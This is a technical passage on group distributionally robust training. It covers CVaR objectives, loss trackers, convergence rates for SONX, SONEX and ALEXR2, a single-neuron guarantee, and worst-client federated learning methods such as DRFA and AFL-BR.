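Ramesh and colleagues avoid the moving groups by using tasks chosen by the designer, and avoid the uninformative loss by setting the weights from the rewards the model earns on each task. When they first used reward alone, nearly all the weight went to the current worst task, then jumped when another became worst. Countdown, a number puzzle, had almost no weight for long stretches. They therefore added a second signal, how much each task had improved at the last step, so that a weak task gets less extra weight if it is already improving.

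Problems whose attempts all earn the same reward contribute no gradient. These were much more common in ARC, a set of pattern puzzles, than in logic puzzles, so equal weights gave ARC less influence on training. To correct this, the sampler keeps drawing problems until those that contribute a gradient match the intended proportions or it reaches a limit.

In a test with nine tasks and a 3-billion-parameter model, the method reached 46.3% accuracy on the worst task. That was 16 percentage points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces problems that give no gradient. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a more varied set of tasks, the method took 5.5 hours to reach 25% accuracy on the worst task, DAPO's final level, compared with 13.3 hours for DAPO. In the nine-task test, putting more emphasis on the worst task lowered average accuracy, as group DRO had done on photographs.

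## CVaR with neural networks on one machine

The methods described so far keep a separate weight for every group. The threshold form of CVaR, s + (1/K) Σ_i (ℓ_i(w) − s)_+, doesn't need these weights, because a group affects the model only if its loss is above the threshold s. However, it is difficult to tell which groups are above s from a few examples at a time.

### How a small batch misleads

An algorithm that compares single examples with the threshold overestimates a group's excess on average. If a group's examples have a loss of 0 or 2 equally often and the threshold s is 1.2, the true excess is zero but the average sampled excess is 0.4. The algorithm also takes a mistaken gradient step for this group whenever it draws a loss of 2. These errors are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel out over a long run.

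Larger batches reduce the error slowly. With ten examples, the batch mean exceeds the threshold of 1.2 about 17% of the time, and the average excess is about 0.05. With a hundred examples, it exceeds the threshold less than 2% of the time. Groups nearer the threshold need far larger batches. If a group's true loss equals s, the average sampled excess is about 0.4 standard deviations of the batch mean, so keeping it down to 0.01 in this example would take about 1,600 examples from that group at every step. Such groups are common because training tends to end with several groups tied at the threshold.

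### A running estimate of each group's loss

The remedy is to remember earlier batches. The algorithm keeps a loss tracker u_i for each group and compares the tracker, not the batch loss, with the threshold. The simplest tracker is a moving average. Whenever the algorithm samples group i, it sets

u_i ← (1 − τ) u_i + τ × (batch loss of group i),

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. The other trackers keep their old values. If the model stood still, a tracker with τ = 0.01 that received one example per update would be about as accurate as a batch of 199 examples.

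But the model changes during training, so the tracker averages losses from older versions of it. If a group's loss falls steadily by 0.01 between updates, a tracker with τ = 0.01 settles about 0.99 above the true loss. A larger τ reduces this lag but makes the estimate noisier.

The MSVR estimator (multi-block-single-probe variance-reduced), which Hu and colleagues take from earlier work on smooth problems, adds a correction for the lag. The algorithm computes the loss of the same batch twice, under the current model and under the previous one, and adds γ times the difference:

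u_i ← (1 − τ) u_i + τ × (batch loss now) + γ × (batch loss now − batch loss under the previous model).

Because both losses come from the same examples, most of the sampling noise cancels in the difference. If the algorithm samples every group at every step, the right weight is γ = 1 − τ, which removes the lag in the example above. If it samples only B of the N groups, each tracker misses the changes in loss between the steps that sample its group. In the theory, γ is then (N − B)/(B(1 − τ)) + (1 − τ). When τ is small, this is close to N/B, the average number of steps between samples of the same group, so the correction multiplies the latest change by roughly that number.

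The moving average stores one number per group, and CVaR adds one more, s. The correction also requires a copy of the previous model, shared by all groups, and a second evaluation of each batch. Even with a thousand groups, the trackers use almost no memory compared with a neural network.

### One step of SONX

Hu and colleagues analyse a simple algorithm built on these trackers, which they call SONX. Applied to CVaR, each step does the following:

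1. Draw B groups at random, and a small batch from each.
2. Update the trackers of those groups.
3. For each drawn group with u_i > s, compute the gradient of its batch loss. Add these gradients up and multiply by N/(KB).
4. Move w a small step against the result, and move s against its own slope, which is 1 minus N/K times the share of drawn groups above the threshold.

In the earlier example, the losses are 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5, with K = 2 and s = 0.65. Here we assume that the trackers are exact and that the algorithm draws two groups per step. If it draws the second and third groups, only the third affects the model, with a coefficient of 1, and s does not change. If it draws the two worst groups, both affect the model and s rises. If it draws the two best, w does not change and s falls. Each of the two worst groups appears in half of all draws, so its average coefficient is 0.5, which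 is its correct CVaR weight.

The convergence proof requires an outer function that is weakly convex, never decreases and has a bounded slope, and CVaR's outer function, (x − s)_+, meets these conditions. The group losses must also be weakly convex, and the loss on each example must change at a bounded rate as w moves. Many image networks violate weak convexity because they contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x). For example, the slope of the loss (1 − max(0, w))² drops from 0 to −2 at w = 0, and adding a quadratic term cannot remove this drop to make the loss convex. The theorem therefore does not guarantee convergence for such networks and is at best a guide.

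### Where the ε⁻⁶ comes from

SONX never computes the Moreau envelope, but the proof uses it to measure progress. Let ŵ be the point that attains the envelope's minimum at the current w, and let G be the direction from the third operation above. After a step of size η, ŵ is still a candidate for the new minimum, so on average

new F_μ ≤ old F_μ + (η/μ) ⟨ŵ − w, G⟩ + η²‖G‖²/(2μ).

The envelope therefore shrinks if the step points towards ŵ, which makes the inner product negative, and if η is small enough to make the last term negligible. With an exact subgradient, weak convexity guarantees that the inner product is negative enough. When trackers replace the true losses, the proof needs an extra term for their error.

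This term is proportional to the error, whereas for smooth functions it would be proportional to the error squared. Suppose s = 1.2, a group's true loss is 1.19 and its tracker is at 1.21. The error is only 0.02, but the algorithm uses a slope of 1 for this group when the correct slope is 0, so no bound on the gradient's error can be small. The proof works because it compares function values instead of gradients. A group so close to the threshold adds almost nothing to the objective, so the error from wrongly including it is at most a small multiple of 0.02.

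Leaving out constants, the average squared norm of the envelope's gradient over T steps is at most

1/(ηT) + 1/(τT) + η + √τ + η/√τ,

where the last two terms are the tracker's noise and its remaining lag. For the gradient to have norm ε, the total must be about ε². The noise term then requires τ of order ε⁴, the lag term requires η of order ε⁴, and the first two terms require T of order ε⁻⁶. With the plain moving average, the lag term is η/τ instead of η/√τ. This forces η down to ε⁶, and T rises to ε⁻⁸. At ε = 0.1, the correction reduces the number of steps from a hundred million to a million, constants aside.

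With unbiased subgradients, the number of steps would be of order ε⁻⁴, so at ε = 0.1 the expectation inside the kinked function still multiplies it by 100. Keeping separate group weights would avoid the bias, but it wouldn't obviously take fewer steps. Hu and colleagues note that earlier methods of that kind need about ε⁻⁶ steps for nonconvex losses with an inner loop, or ε⁻⁸ without one.

The full bound on the number of steps is of order N/(B√b) × ε⁻⁶, where b is the number of examples per drawn group. Drawing twice as many groups halves the number of steps and leaves the total number of examples unchanged. Raising b from 1 to 16 cuts the number of steps by a factor of only 4, so the total number of examples rises fourfold.

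The theory's settings don't work well in practice. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a small positive γ gave faster convergence than γ = 0, but with γ above 1, which the theory requires, training might not converge. They also used τ = 0.9, whereas the theorem requires τ to be at most 1/2 and to shrink with ε⁴.

### Why averaging the gradients does not help at a kink

Most neural networks are trained with momentum, which replaces the latest gradient with a moving average of recent ones, or with Adam, which also adjusts the step size for each parameter. This averaging improves the convergence rate on smooth problems. There, the gradient changes little when the parameters change a little, so an average of past gradients is a good estimate of the current one.

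Kinks in the objective violate this condition. Suppose the objective is |x|, x decreases past zero in tiny steps, and a moving average of the slope gives weight 0.1 to each new value. The average is +1 before the crossing and stays positive for six steps afterwards, although the true slope is now −1. Smaller steps don't reduce this error, because the slope jumps by 2 whatever the step size. SONX therefore averages the losses but not the gradients, and it takes plain gradient steps. In their 2025 work on momentum methods, Chen and colleagues left SONX out of one experiment because plain gradient steps failed to train the Transformer used there.

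### Smoothing the kink

Chen and colleagues restore momentum by replacing the outer function with its Moreau envelope. For (x)_+ with smoothing parameter μ, the envelope is zero for negative x, x²/(2μ) between 0 and μ, and x − μ/2 above that. Its slope rises linearly from 0 to 1 over an interval of length μ instead of jumping at the threshold. With μ = 0.1, a group whose loss is 0.04 above the threshold has 40% of its full influence. Safe KL also smooths the jump, but with an S-shaped curve.

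SONEX uses the same trackers as SONX, takes the slopes from the ramp, and feeds the gradients into momentum or an Adam-type update. It needs smooth group losses. If μ is proportional to ε, the smoothed objective differs from the original by at most a multiple of ε, but its gradient can change at a rate of order 1/ε. An error in a tracker shifts the gradient by about 1/ε times that error, so the trackers must still be accurate to ε² and τ must still be of order ε⁴. But the step size can be of order ε³ instead of ε⁴, which reduces the number of steps to order ε⁻⁵, or a hundred thousand instead of a million at ε = 0.1.

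The same order holds for Adam-type steps if every parameter's step size stays between two fixed multiples of η. The bound grows as the 2.5th power of the ratio of the larger multiple to the smaller, so a ratio of ten multiplies it by about 316.

A second algorithm, ALEXR2, also handles non-smooth group losses, as long as they are weakly convex. It smooths the outer function, applies a Moreau envelope to the whole objective, and actually approximates ŵ. An inner loop of order ε⁻³ steps starts from the current w and minimises the smoothed CVaR objective plus a penalty on the distance from w. The difference between w and the loop's final point, divided by the envelope's parameter, approximates the envelope's gradient, which the outer loop uses to take a momentum step. About ε⁻² outer steps suffice, so the total is again of order ε⁻⁵, up to logarithmic factors.

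ALEXR2 benefits more than SONEX from large batches. Raising the number of examples per group from 1 to 16 can cut the number of steps by a factor of 16 for ALEXR2, against 4 for SONEX. But ALEXR2 requires an inner loop, whose length the user has to choose.

| Method | Group losses | Steps | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONX, moving average | weakly convex | ε⁻⁸ | nearly ε-stationary |
| SONX, with correction | weakly convex | ε⁻⁶ | nearly ε-stationary |
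| SONEX | smooth | ε⁻⁵ | approximately ε-stationary |
| ALEXR2 | weakly convex | ε⁻⁵ | nearly ε-stationary for the smoothed objective |

### A weaker kind of stationary point

The last column of the table matters as much as the exponents. SONEX reaches what Chen and colleagues call an approximate ε-stationary point. At such a point w, there are numbers t_i, each within ε of the group loss ℓ_i(w), such that evaluating the outer function's slopes at t_i instead of ℓ_i(w) gives a gradient of norm at most ε. Loosely, the gradient would be small if each group's loss were slightly different, but there may be no nearby model with those losses.

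If two groups have losses 1 + 0.1w and 1 − 0.1w, and K = 1, the objective is 1 + 0.1|w|, which has its kink and its minimum at w = 0. At w = 0.1 the losses are 1.01 and 0.99. Changing each loss by 0.01 makes them equal, which allows equal weights, and the two gradients then cancel. The point is therefore approximately ε-stationary for ε = 0.01. But it is not nearly ε-stationary, because the objective's slope there and the distance to the kink are both 0.1, ten times ε. With flatter losses the kink could be even further away.

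Chen and colleagues close this gap by assuming that, for small enough ε, the N × N matrix of inner products between the groups' gradients has smallest eigenvalue at least some fixed δ > 0 at every ε-stationary point of the smoothed objective. The gradients are then far from linearly dependent, so a small change in w can adjust each group's loss separately. The proof uses gradient descent from w to reach a model whose losses are exactly the t_i, and shows that this model is within 4CNε/δ of w, where C bounds the slopes of the group losses. An approximate ε-stationary point is therefore also nearly stationary, with a tolerance that is a constant multiple of ε.

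For CVaR, this condition can't hold for the gradients with respect to w alone. At a stationary point some weighted mean of the group gradients is zero, so the gradients are linearly dependent. If the weighted mean has norm ε, the smallest eigenvalue is at most Nε², which eventually drops below any fixed δ. The condition can hold if s is treated as a parameter and the tracked quantity is ℓ_i(w) − s, because each group's gradient then gains an entry of −1 and the weighted mean no longer vanishes. The proof still works because the separate term s in the objective has a constant slope. With this change, the smallest eigenvalue in the two-group example is 0.02.

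Even this version fails when the network fits every group perfectly. If every example's loss is at its minimum of zero, the group gradients with respect to w are all zero. Only the entries of −1 remain, and they are the same for every group, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero. This failure is harmless because a model with no gradient in any group is already stationary. The failure matters more when the network fits some groups perfectly and others badly. Two perfectly fitted groups make the eigenvalue zero, even if their losses are far below the threshold and don't affect the objective. The theorem requires the condition to hold for all groups, though requiring it only for those near the threshold would probably be enough.

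Chen and colleagues measured the smallest eigenvalue at the end of training and found it positive. It was between 0.021 and 0.035 in three runs on Camelyon17, which has 30 groups, and 0.27 and 0.90 in two runs on CelebA, which has 16. If these figures refer to gradients with respect to w, as the notation suggests, they also imply that no weighting of the groups gives a mean gradient of norm below 0.026 on Camelyon17 or 0.13 on CelebA, so the networks had not come close to a stationary point of the CVaR objective.

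The theorem also requires ε to be at most δ²/(16NC²L), where L bounds how fast the group gradients change. With C and L set to 1 and the lowest eigenvalue from Camelyon17, this limit is about 9 × 10⁻⁷, and ε⁻⁵ steps would be more than 10³⁰. The guarantee that approximately stationary points are nearly stationary is therefore of no practical use for networks like these.

### Tests with 16 to 1,252 groups

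Chen and colleagues compared SONEX with SONX and with the 2019 algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, adapted to CVaR, on three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Groups | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | find tumour tissue in microscope images | 30, by hospital and slide | DenseNet-121 |
| Amazon | tell positive from negative reviews | 1,252, by reviewer | DistilBERT |
| CelebA | recognise blond hair | 16, by four attributes | ResNet-50 |

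All the networks were pretrained. The target was the mean loss of the worst 15% of groups, so K was 4.5 on Camelyon17, 187.8 on Amazon and 2.4 on CelebA. Each method ran three times on each dataset.

The results are three plots of training loss, one for each dataset, and one plot of test accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude from them that SONEX performs better than both alternatives. The comparison doesn't show why, because SONEX used Adam-type steps and SONX used plain gradient steps, so the advantage could come from Adam rather than from smoothing. A run of SONX with Adam would have helped to separate the two, even without a theorem behind it. They also left out average-loss training and balanced sampling, simple methods that had come close to group DRO on CelebA in earlier studies. They tested ALEXR2 only on a task with fairness constraints, not on group DRO.

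The settings were again far from the theory. Each step drew 8 groups on Camelyon17 and Amazon, and 4 on CelebA. For small τ, the prescribed correction weight is about 4 on Camelyon17 and CelebA and about 157 on Amazon, but the values tried in the experiments ranged from 0.01 to 0.2. A weight of 157 would extrapolate the change from a single step over 157 steps, which seems very risky when each batch holds only a few examples per group. With the small weights, a tracker on Amazon may be badly out of date, because each reviewer is drawn only about once every 157 steps.

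The smoothing parameter was one of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. When it is 1, the ramp is at least 1 wide, while random guessing between two labels gives a loss of only 0.69. So hardly any group would reach its full CVaR weight, and the objective would behave more like a gentle reweighting by loss than an average over the worst 15%.

Results on another problem suggest that smoothing has no inherent advantage. Hu and colleagues tested SONX on partial AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones and has the same kinked structure. On their largest dataset of molecules, SONX scored 0.158 and a method that optimised a smooth substitute scored 0.143. They attribute the difference to SONX optimising the exact objective. On a smaller dataset, the difference between the two scores, 0.070 and 0.068, was well within the noise.

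### Linearising each group separately

*Stochastic Compositional Optimization via Hybrid Momentum Frank–Wolfe* (Chayti and Fakhouri, 2026) handles the kink without smoothing it. The algorithm tracks each group's loss and keeps a moving average of its gradient. Averaging works because each group's loss is smooth and the kink appears only when the objective combines them. The algorithm uses the averages to build a linear prediction of every group's loss, finds the model that minimises the CVaR of those predictions within a bounded set, and moves part of the way towards it.

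After T steps, the expected gap is of order T^(−1/4), where the gap is the improvement available at the current model according to the exact linear predictions. Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps. This rate is not directly comparable with SONEX's, which looks slower but uses a different measure. Under the simplest conversion, the envelope gradient has norm ε only once the gap is about ε², which takes on the order of ε⁻⁸ steps. Each step also needs samples from every group, and the algorithm stores a full gradient for each group. This is manageable for the film-rating models in Chayti and Fakhouri's tests, but a neural network with 1,252 groups would require storing 1,252 gradients, each as large as the network itself.

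With one group, CVaR is ordinary training. For an algorithm that has only unbiased gradients of a smooth loss, Arjevani and colleagues' lower bound for ordinary training is ε⁻⁴. Under those conditions, a better algorithm could therefore improve on ε⁻⁵ by at most a factor of about 1/ε.

### A bound on the loss of a single neuron

All these guarantees concern slopes, and a model with a small slope can still have a high loss. In January 2026, Cao, Li and colleagues gave a guarantee about the model itself for a single neuron, the simplest nonconvex case. The neuron predicts σ(w·x) for an input x, where σ is a known function such as the ReLU. The loss is the squared error, and the labels may be wrong in arbitrary ways. They note that reaching a stationary point does not guarantee learning, even with one neuron and one group.

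Let w* be the best neuron for the worst-group objective and OPT the loss of w* on its worst group. The algorithm returns a ŵ with

‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ C × OPT + ε,

with high probability, for a constant C greater than 1. Cao and colleagues then bound the loss of ŵ under the group weights that are worst for w*. Those need not be the worst weights for ŵ, but the distance bound covers every group. On any group, the predictions of ŵ and w* differ by an average squared amount of at most a constant times ‖ŵ − w*‖², and w* itself has a loss of at most OPT. The worst-group loss of ŵ is therefore also at most a constant times OPT, plus a multiple of ε.

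Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method needs about d/ε² examples from each group, where d is the number of inputs to the neuron. The total over N groups, Nd/ε², matches the best possible order in N and ε for convex group DRO. Like the 2019 algorithm, the method updates explicit group weights, but it also extrapolates them from their recent changes before each model update.

The result relies on strong assumptions. The algorithm must know which group each example belongs to. The function σ must be convex, nondecreasing and zero at zero, and it must rise at no less than some fixed rate for positive inputs. In every group, extreme inputs must be exponentially rare in every direction. For any w, the inputs in each group on which the neuron is clearly active must also vary in all directions. Gaussian inputs that vary in all directions satisfy this last condition, but a group of photographs that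 all share one background might not.

The theorem covers the plain worst-group loss, which is CVaR with K = 1, and versions with a KL or similar penalty, but not the cap for larger K. The constant factor also limits the guarantee. The learned neuron fits every group almost perfectly if the best neuron does, but noisy labels in one group make OPT large and the bound loose for all groups, including those that a neuron could predict well. No efficient algorithm can bring the factor down to 1 in this setting, even with a single group.

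## Worst-client training with the weights kept on the server

Single-machine methods assume that the algorithm can sample from any group at any step. When each group's data stay with a separate client, the server can get a client's loss only by communicating with it. Agnostic federated learning, which Mohri and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats each client as a group and minimises the largest client loss. The server keeps the N client weights. At every step it collects losses and gradients from the clients, raises the weights of those with high losses, and moves the model against the weighted gradient.

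For convex losses, this takes on the order of ε⁻² steps to reach error ε, and each step is a communication round. If the clients instead take many local steps per round, as in federated averaging, the weights have to stay fixed during those steps because only the server can compare the clients' losses.

### One round of DRFA

Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging*, combine local steps with worst-client weights. Each round of their algorithm, DRFA, has five operations:

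1. The server draws m clients, choosing client i with probability p_i, and sends them the current model. It also picks a random step number t′ between 1 and τ.
2. Each of these clients takes τ local gradient steps on its own data. It sends back its final model and the model it had after step t′.
3. The server averages the final models to get the next shared model. It averages the models from step t′ to get a snapshot.
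4. The server draws another m clients, this time with equal chances, and sends them the snapshot. Each returns the snapshot's loss on a small batch of its data.
5. The server multiplies each of these losses by N/m, by τ and by a step size γ, and adds the result to that client's weight. It then replaces the weights with the nearest weights that are non-negative and sum to one.

The server samples clients by weight in the first operation, so it can take a plain average of their models afterwards. The fourth operation samples clients uniformly because a client with almost no weight would otherwise rarely report its loss, and the server wouldn't detect if that client had become the worst.

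The snapshot makes up for the missing weight updates. If the clients communicated after every step, the server would update each client's weight τ times, each time adding γ times the client's loss on the newest model. DRFA replaces the sum of these τ losses with τ times the loss at one randomly chosen step. Suppose a client's losses at the averaged model over four local steps are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, which sum to 2.2. The snapshot gives 3.2, 2.4, 2.0 or 1.2 with equal probability, which averages to 2.2. Always using the final model would give 1.2, which understates the loss of a client that improves during the round. The random choice adds noise, and the variance of the estimate grows as τ².

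Because of the snapshot, a round of DRFA also transfers about twice as many models as a round of federated averaging. The selected clients each receive one model and return two, and m more clients receive the snapshot.

### From steps to rounds

For convex losses, Deng and colleagues prove that DRFA's error after T local steps is of order T^(−3/8), with T^(3/4) communication rounds. Reaching error ε therefore takes on the order of ε^(−8/3) steps, and raising this to the power 3/4 gives ε⁻² rounds. Agnostic federated learning, which communicates at every step, needs the same order of rounds. Deng and colleagues present DRFA as a large saving because they compare rounds for the same number of steps, but DRFA needs more steps to reach the same error.

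For nonconvex losses, the theorem bounds the average squared norm of the Moreau envelope's gradient. With τ = T^(1/4) local steps per round, this average is of order T^(−1/8). For the gradient itself to have norm ε, its square must be ε², so

T^(−1/8) = ε² gives T = ε⁻¹⁶ local steps and T^(3/4) = ε⁻¹² rounds.

If each step uses one example, the m participating clients together process on the order of m × ε⁻¹⁶ examples. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.1 gives 10¹⁶ steps and 10¹² rounds.

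If DRFA communicates after every step instead, the number of rounds is of order ε⁻⁸ in the accuracy, or a hundred million at ε = 0.1. The theorem's constants also depend on the number of clients, N. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Learning via Faster Convergence and Compression* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence explicit. When a fixed share of the clients takes part in each round, the number of rounds is of order N²ε⁻⁸ for the fully synchronised version and ε⁻¹² + N²ε⁻⁸ for the version with local steps. According to these bounds, local steps never reduce the order of the number of rounds. If a share q of the clients takes part, N² becomes N²/q², so using a tenth of the clients multiplies that term by 100.

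### What frozen weights cost

The server's weights stay fixed between rounds, so they may become outdated while the clients train. In the earlier example with losses w² and (w − 1)², suppose training starts at w = 0.1, where the second client is much worse off, and the server has set the weights to 0.2 and 0.8. The best model for these weights is w = 0.8. If the clients take ten local steps with a step size of 0.1, the weighted average of their models reaches about 0.72, well past the group DRO solution of 0.5. The first client is now worse off, with a loss of 0.53 compared with 0.08 for the second. If the server had updated the weights after every step, it could have begun to correct them during the round.

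The remedy is a smaller model step η, so that the model moves less in each round, but training then takes more steps. In the inequality that Bai and colleagues derive for DRFA, the main terms that depend on η are

1/(ηT) + η√(τT).

The first term shrinks as the model makes progress. The second grows with τ and bounds how far the model can move during a stretch of training in which the proof compares the weights with one fixed choice. Deng and colleagues set η in proportion to T^(−3/4). With τ = T^(1/4), the two terms are of order T^(−1/4) and T^(−1/8), and the larger one produces the ε⁻¹⁶.

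The inequality gives a better bound if η is of order T^(−13/16). Both terms are then of order T^(−3/16), and the number of rounds falls to N²ε⁻⁸. The extra rounds in the published bound therefore come from the step size, not from the local steps. The retuned method still only matches the fully synchronised version in rounds, and it takes more local steps, whose number grows with 1/ε to the power 32/3 instead of 8.

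### Restarting the weights in blocks

AFL-BR, an algorithm by Bai and colleagues, still communicates at every step and instead reduces the dependence on N. In each round, every client draws one example and sends its loss and gradient to the server. The server returns the weighted sum of the gradients, and all clients take the same model step. The server updates the weights by the exponential rule of the 2019 group DRO algorithm, but resets them all to 1/N every B = ⌈√T⌉ rounds.

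The reason for the restarts lies in the proof. The bound on the envelope's gradient depends on the gap between the worst client's loss and the weighted loss that the algorithm actually reduces,

max_i ℓ_i(w) − Σ_i p_i ℓ_i(w),

averaged over training. The standard theory of exponential weights bounds this kind of gap when the comparison is with one fixed client. Here the worst client changes as the model moves. Two nearly tied clients might swap places at every step, and a bound that counts the swaps would then grow as fast as T and prove nothing.

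So the proof divides training into blocks of B rounds. Within each block it makes the comparison with client k, the worst client at the start of the block. The gap at any later round of the block is then the sum of two errors:

[max_i ℓ_i(w) − ℓ_k(w)] + [ℓ_k(w) − Σ_i p_i ℓ_i(w)].

The first bracketed expression is the error from comparing with an outdated worst client. It is zero at the start of the block. If no client's loss has a slope above G, then moving the model a distance d lowers client k's loss by at most Gd and raises any other client's by at most Gd, so the error is at most 2Gd. Within a block, d is at most of order ηB, so short blocks and small model steps keep the error small.

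### Where log N comes from

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the shortfall of the weighted loss below client k's loss. A bound follows from watching client k's weight. Taking the logarithm of the exponential rule shows that each update raises log p_k by at least

η_p × (ℓ_k − Σ_i p_i ℓ_i) − cη_p²,

where c is a constant that depends on the range of the losses. Whenever the weighted loss is well below client k's loss, then, client k's weight grows. But a weight can't exceed 1, so log p_k can't exceed 0. It starts the block at log(1/N) = −log N, and its total rise over the block is therefore at most log N. Adding up the B updates and dividing by η_p B gives

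average shortfall ≤ log N/(η_p B) + cη_p.

The best step size η_p is of order √(log N/B), which makes the bound the same order. In their full argument, Bai and colleagues replace c with a constant that depends only on the sampling noise, so the losses need no upper limit.

Without the restart, no fixed number would bound the rise in log p_k for every block, because client k might start a block with a tiny weight after a long run of low losses. From a weight of 10⁻⁵⁰, log p_k could rise by as much as 115, whereas from equal weights among 100 clients it can rise by at most 4.6.

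With B = √T and η of order T^(−3/4), the error from the outdated comparison is of order T^(−1/4), and the shortfall is of order √(log N) × T^(−1/4). The squared gradient of the envelope has the same order as the larger of these. Setting it equal to ε² gives

T = (log N)² ε⁻⁸ rounds.

Both papers state a rate of T^(−1/8), but Deng and colleagues' rate is for the squared gradient and Bai and colleagues' is for the gradient itself.

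The N² in DRFA's bound comes from its different weight update. DRFA adds the losses to the weights and projects the result. The analysis of this update depends on the squared length of the vector of N losses, which can be N times the largest squared loss. The table compares the bounds, including that of stochastic gradient descent ascent (SGDA), a general method that takes ordinary gradient steps in both the model and the weights. The last column omits constants.

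| Method | Rounds | With N = 100, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SGDA | N^(7/2) ε⁻⁸ | 10¹⁵ |
| DRFA, local steps | ε⁻¹² + N²ε⁻⁸ | 2 × 10¹² |
| DRFA, fully synchronised | N²ε⁻⁸ | 10¹² |
| AFL-BR | (log N)² ε⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁹ |

Even two billion rounds are impractical, so the bounds are more useful for predicting how the methods scale with N than for planning a training run. Going from 100 to 1,000 clients multiplies the fully synchronised DRFA bound by 100 and the AFL-BR bound by 2.25.

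The restarts also limit how strongly AFL-BR can concentrate on one client. With 100 clients, T = 5,000 and a noise level of 1, the theorem's step size is about 0.51. If one client's loss is 1 above all the others', that client has half the total weight after about 9 of the 71 rounds in a block. If its loss is only 0.1 higher, reaching half would take 90 rounds, so the next restart comes first. The theorem still holds because such a small gap adds little to the error. Closing these small gaps between clients would require longer blocks or larger weight steps.

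Other methods for the plain maximum have smaller exponents under other conditions. Bai and colleagues cite one with nested inner loops whose rate corresponds to ε⁻⁶ steps. Another achieves ε⁻⁴ if the model stays within a bounded region and the solution satisfies strict complementarity, which roughly means that every client tied for worst has positive weight. Strict complementarity is hard to check before training.

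AFL-BR requires every client to take part in every round, a limitation that the round counts don't reflect. Full participation is practical for four hospitals but not for a million phones. DRFA needs only m clients at a time.

### Tests with 10 to 1,000 clients

In experiments, local steps reduce the number of rounds needed, whatever the bounds imply. Deng and colleagues gave each of ten clients a single class from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and trained a logistic regression model. With ten local steps per round, DRFA reached 50% accuracy on the worst client in fewer rounds than agnostic federated learning, although it took more local steps. Ordinary federated averaging had not reached that level after 300 rounds. Over the first 100 rounds, DRFA's overall accuracy was about as high as federated averaging's. Raising the number of local steps per round from 5 to 15 reduced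 the rounds needed but increased the total number of steps.

Bai and colleagues tested how the methods scale on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 62 classes, with each writer as a client. They trained a small convolutional network for 5,000 steps on the 20, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 writers with the most examples. DRFA took three local steps per round. To make the comparison even, they changed DRFA so that all clients took part in every round. They counted the rounds until the worst client's test accuracy first reached a target, averaged over five runs.

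AFL-BR and DRFA needed about the same number of rounds with 20 and 50 clients. With 100, 500 and 1,000 clients, AFL-BR needed fewer rounds than both DRFA and SGDA. This fits the theory, in which the advantage of a log N dependence over an N² dependence grows with the number of clients, N.

However, the target accuracy was between 70% and 72% for up to 100 clients, 48% for 500 and 46% for 1,000. The results therefore compare the methods fairly at each number of clients, but they don't show how the number of rounds needed to reach a fixed accuracy grows with N. They also don't separate the effect of the restarts from that of the exponential rule, because both rival methods use projection and the test included no version of AFL-BR without restarts.

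In a second test, ten clients each held most of the examples of one class, from Fashion-MNIST or the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. AFL-BR needed fewer rounds than agnostic federated learning to reach a given worst-client accuracy, and did at least as well as DRFA. DRFA again needed fewer rounds than agnostic federated learning, even though its published bound is worse than that of its fully synchronised version.

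### Sending fewer numbers per round

A compressed variant, AFL-COM, reduces the size of each message instead of the number of rounds. A client sends only some entries of its gradient vector, either the k largest (Top-k) or k chosen at random (Rand-k), and stores the rest to add to its next message. This correction can go wrong when client weights change. An error left over from a round in which the client had a weight of 0.01 might reach the server when its weight is 0.5, and would then count 50 times too much. AFL-COM avoids this by having each client multiply its gradient by its current weight before compressing it. The server compresses its reply in the same way. If all machines use the same random seed for Rand-k, they choose the same entries, so the server's compression discards nothing more. Bai and colleagues prove that the number of rounds keeps the same order if the share of entries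 sent is at least about (log N)^(−1/4) for Top-k, or (log N)^(−1/2) for Rand-k with a shared seed. For ten clients, ignoring constants, these shares are 81% and 66%, which would be a modest saving. In the experiments with ten clients, they sent only 30% and 10% of the entries, and worst-client accuracy per round stayed close to that of AFL-BR. Rand-k needed the least communication for a given accuracy.

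### Client drift and unrepresentative data

Local steps have a second drawback besides the frozen weights. Each client's steps pull the model towards that client's own optimum, and with more steps the average of the clients' models can differ more from the result of following the weighted gradient. This is known as client drift. Krouka, Ben Issaid and Bennis (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization*, correct it by changing the loss that each client minimises locally to

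ℓ_i(w) − ⟨g_i, w⟩ + (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖².

Here w̄ is the shared model, g_i is a stored estimate of the client's own gradient, and μ sets the strength of the pull towards w̄. If g_i equals the gradient of ℓ_i at w̄, the two cancel there, so the local steps no longer move the model away from w̄. The method, called DRDM, otherwise follows DRFA, including the random snapshot.

Krouka and colleagues prove convergence for convex losses only, with an error of order T^(−3/8) and T^(3/4) rounds, the same as for DRFA. The bound still contains a term for the differences between the clients' gradients, so the theory shows no benefit from the correction, but the experiments do show one. With 30 clients, 20 drawn in each round, DRDM had higher worst-client accuracy than DRFA and three other methods. It reached 85% on the worst client in 48 rounds with 5 local steps per round, and in 25 rounds with 30 local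 steps. Each participant's total local steps rose from 240 to 750, so on a battery-powered device the extra computation could outweigh the reduction in communication.

Small clients raise a different problem, because a few examples may not represent a client's data well. Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, point out that Mohri and colleagues' bound for the loss on new data depends on the smallest number of examples held by any client. On phones this is typically a few hundred, which makes the bound loose. Treating clusters of similar clients as groups gives each group more data, but there is then no guarantee for individual clients.

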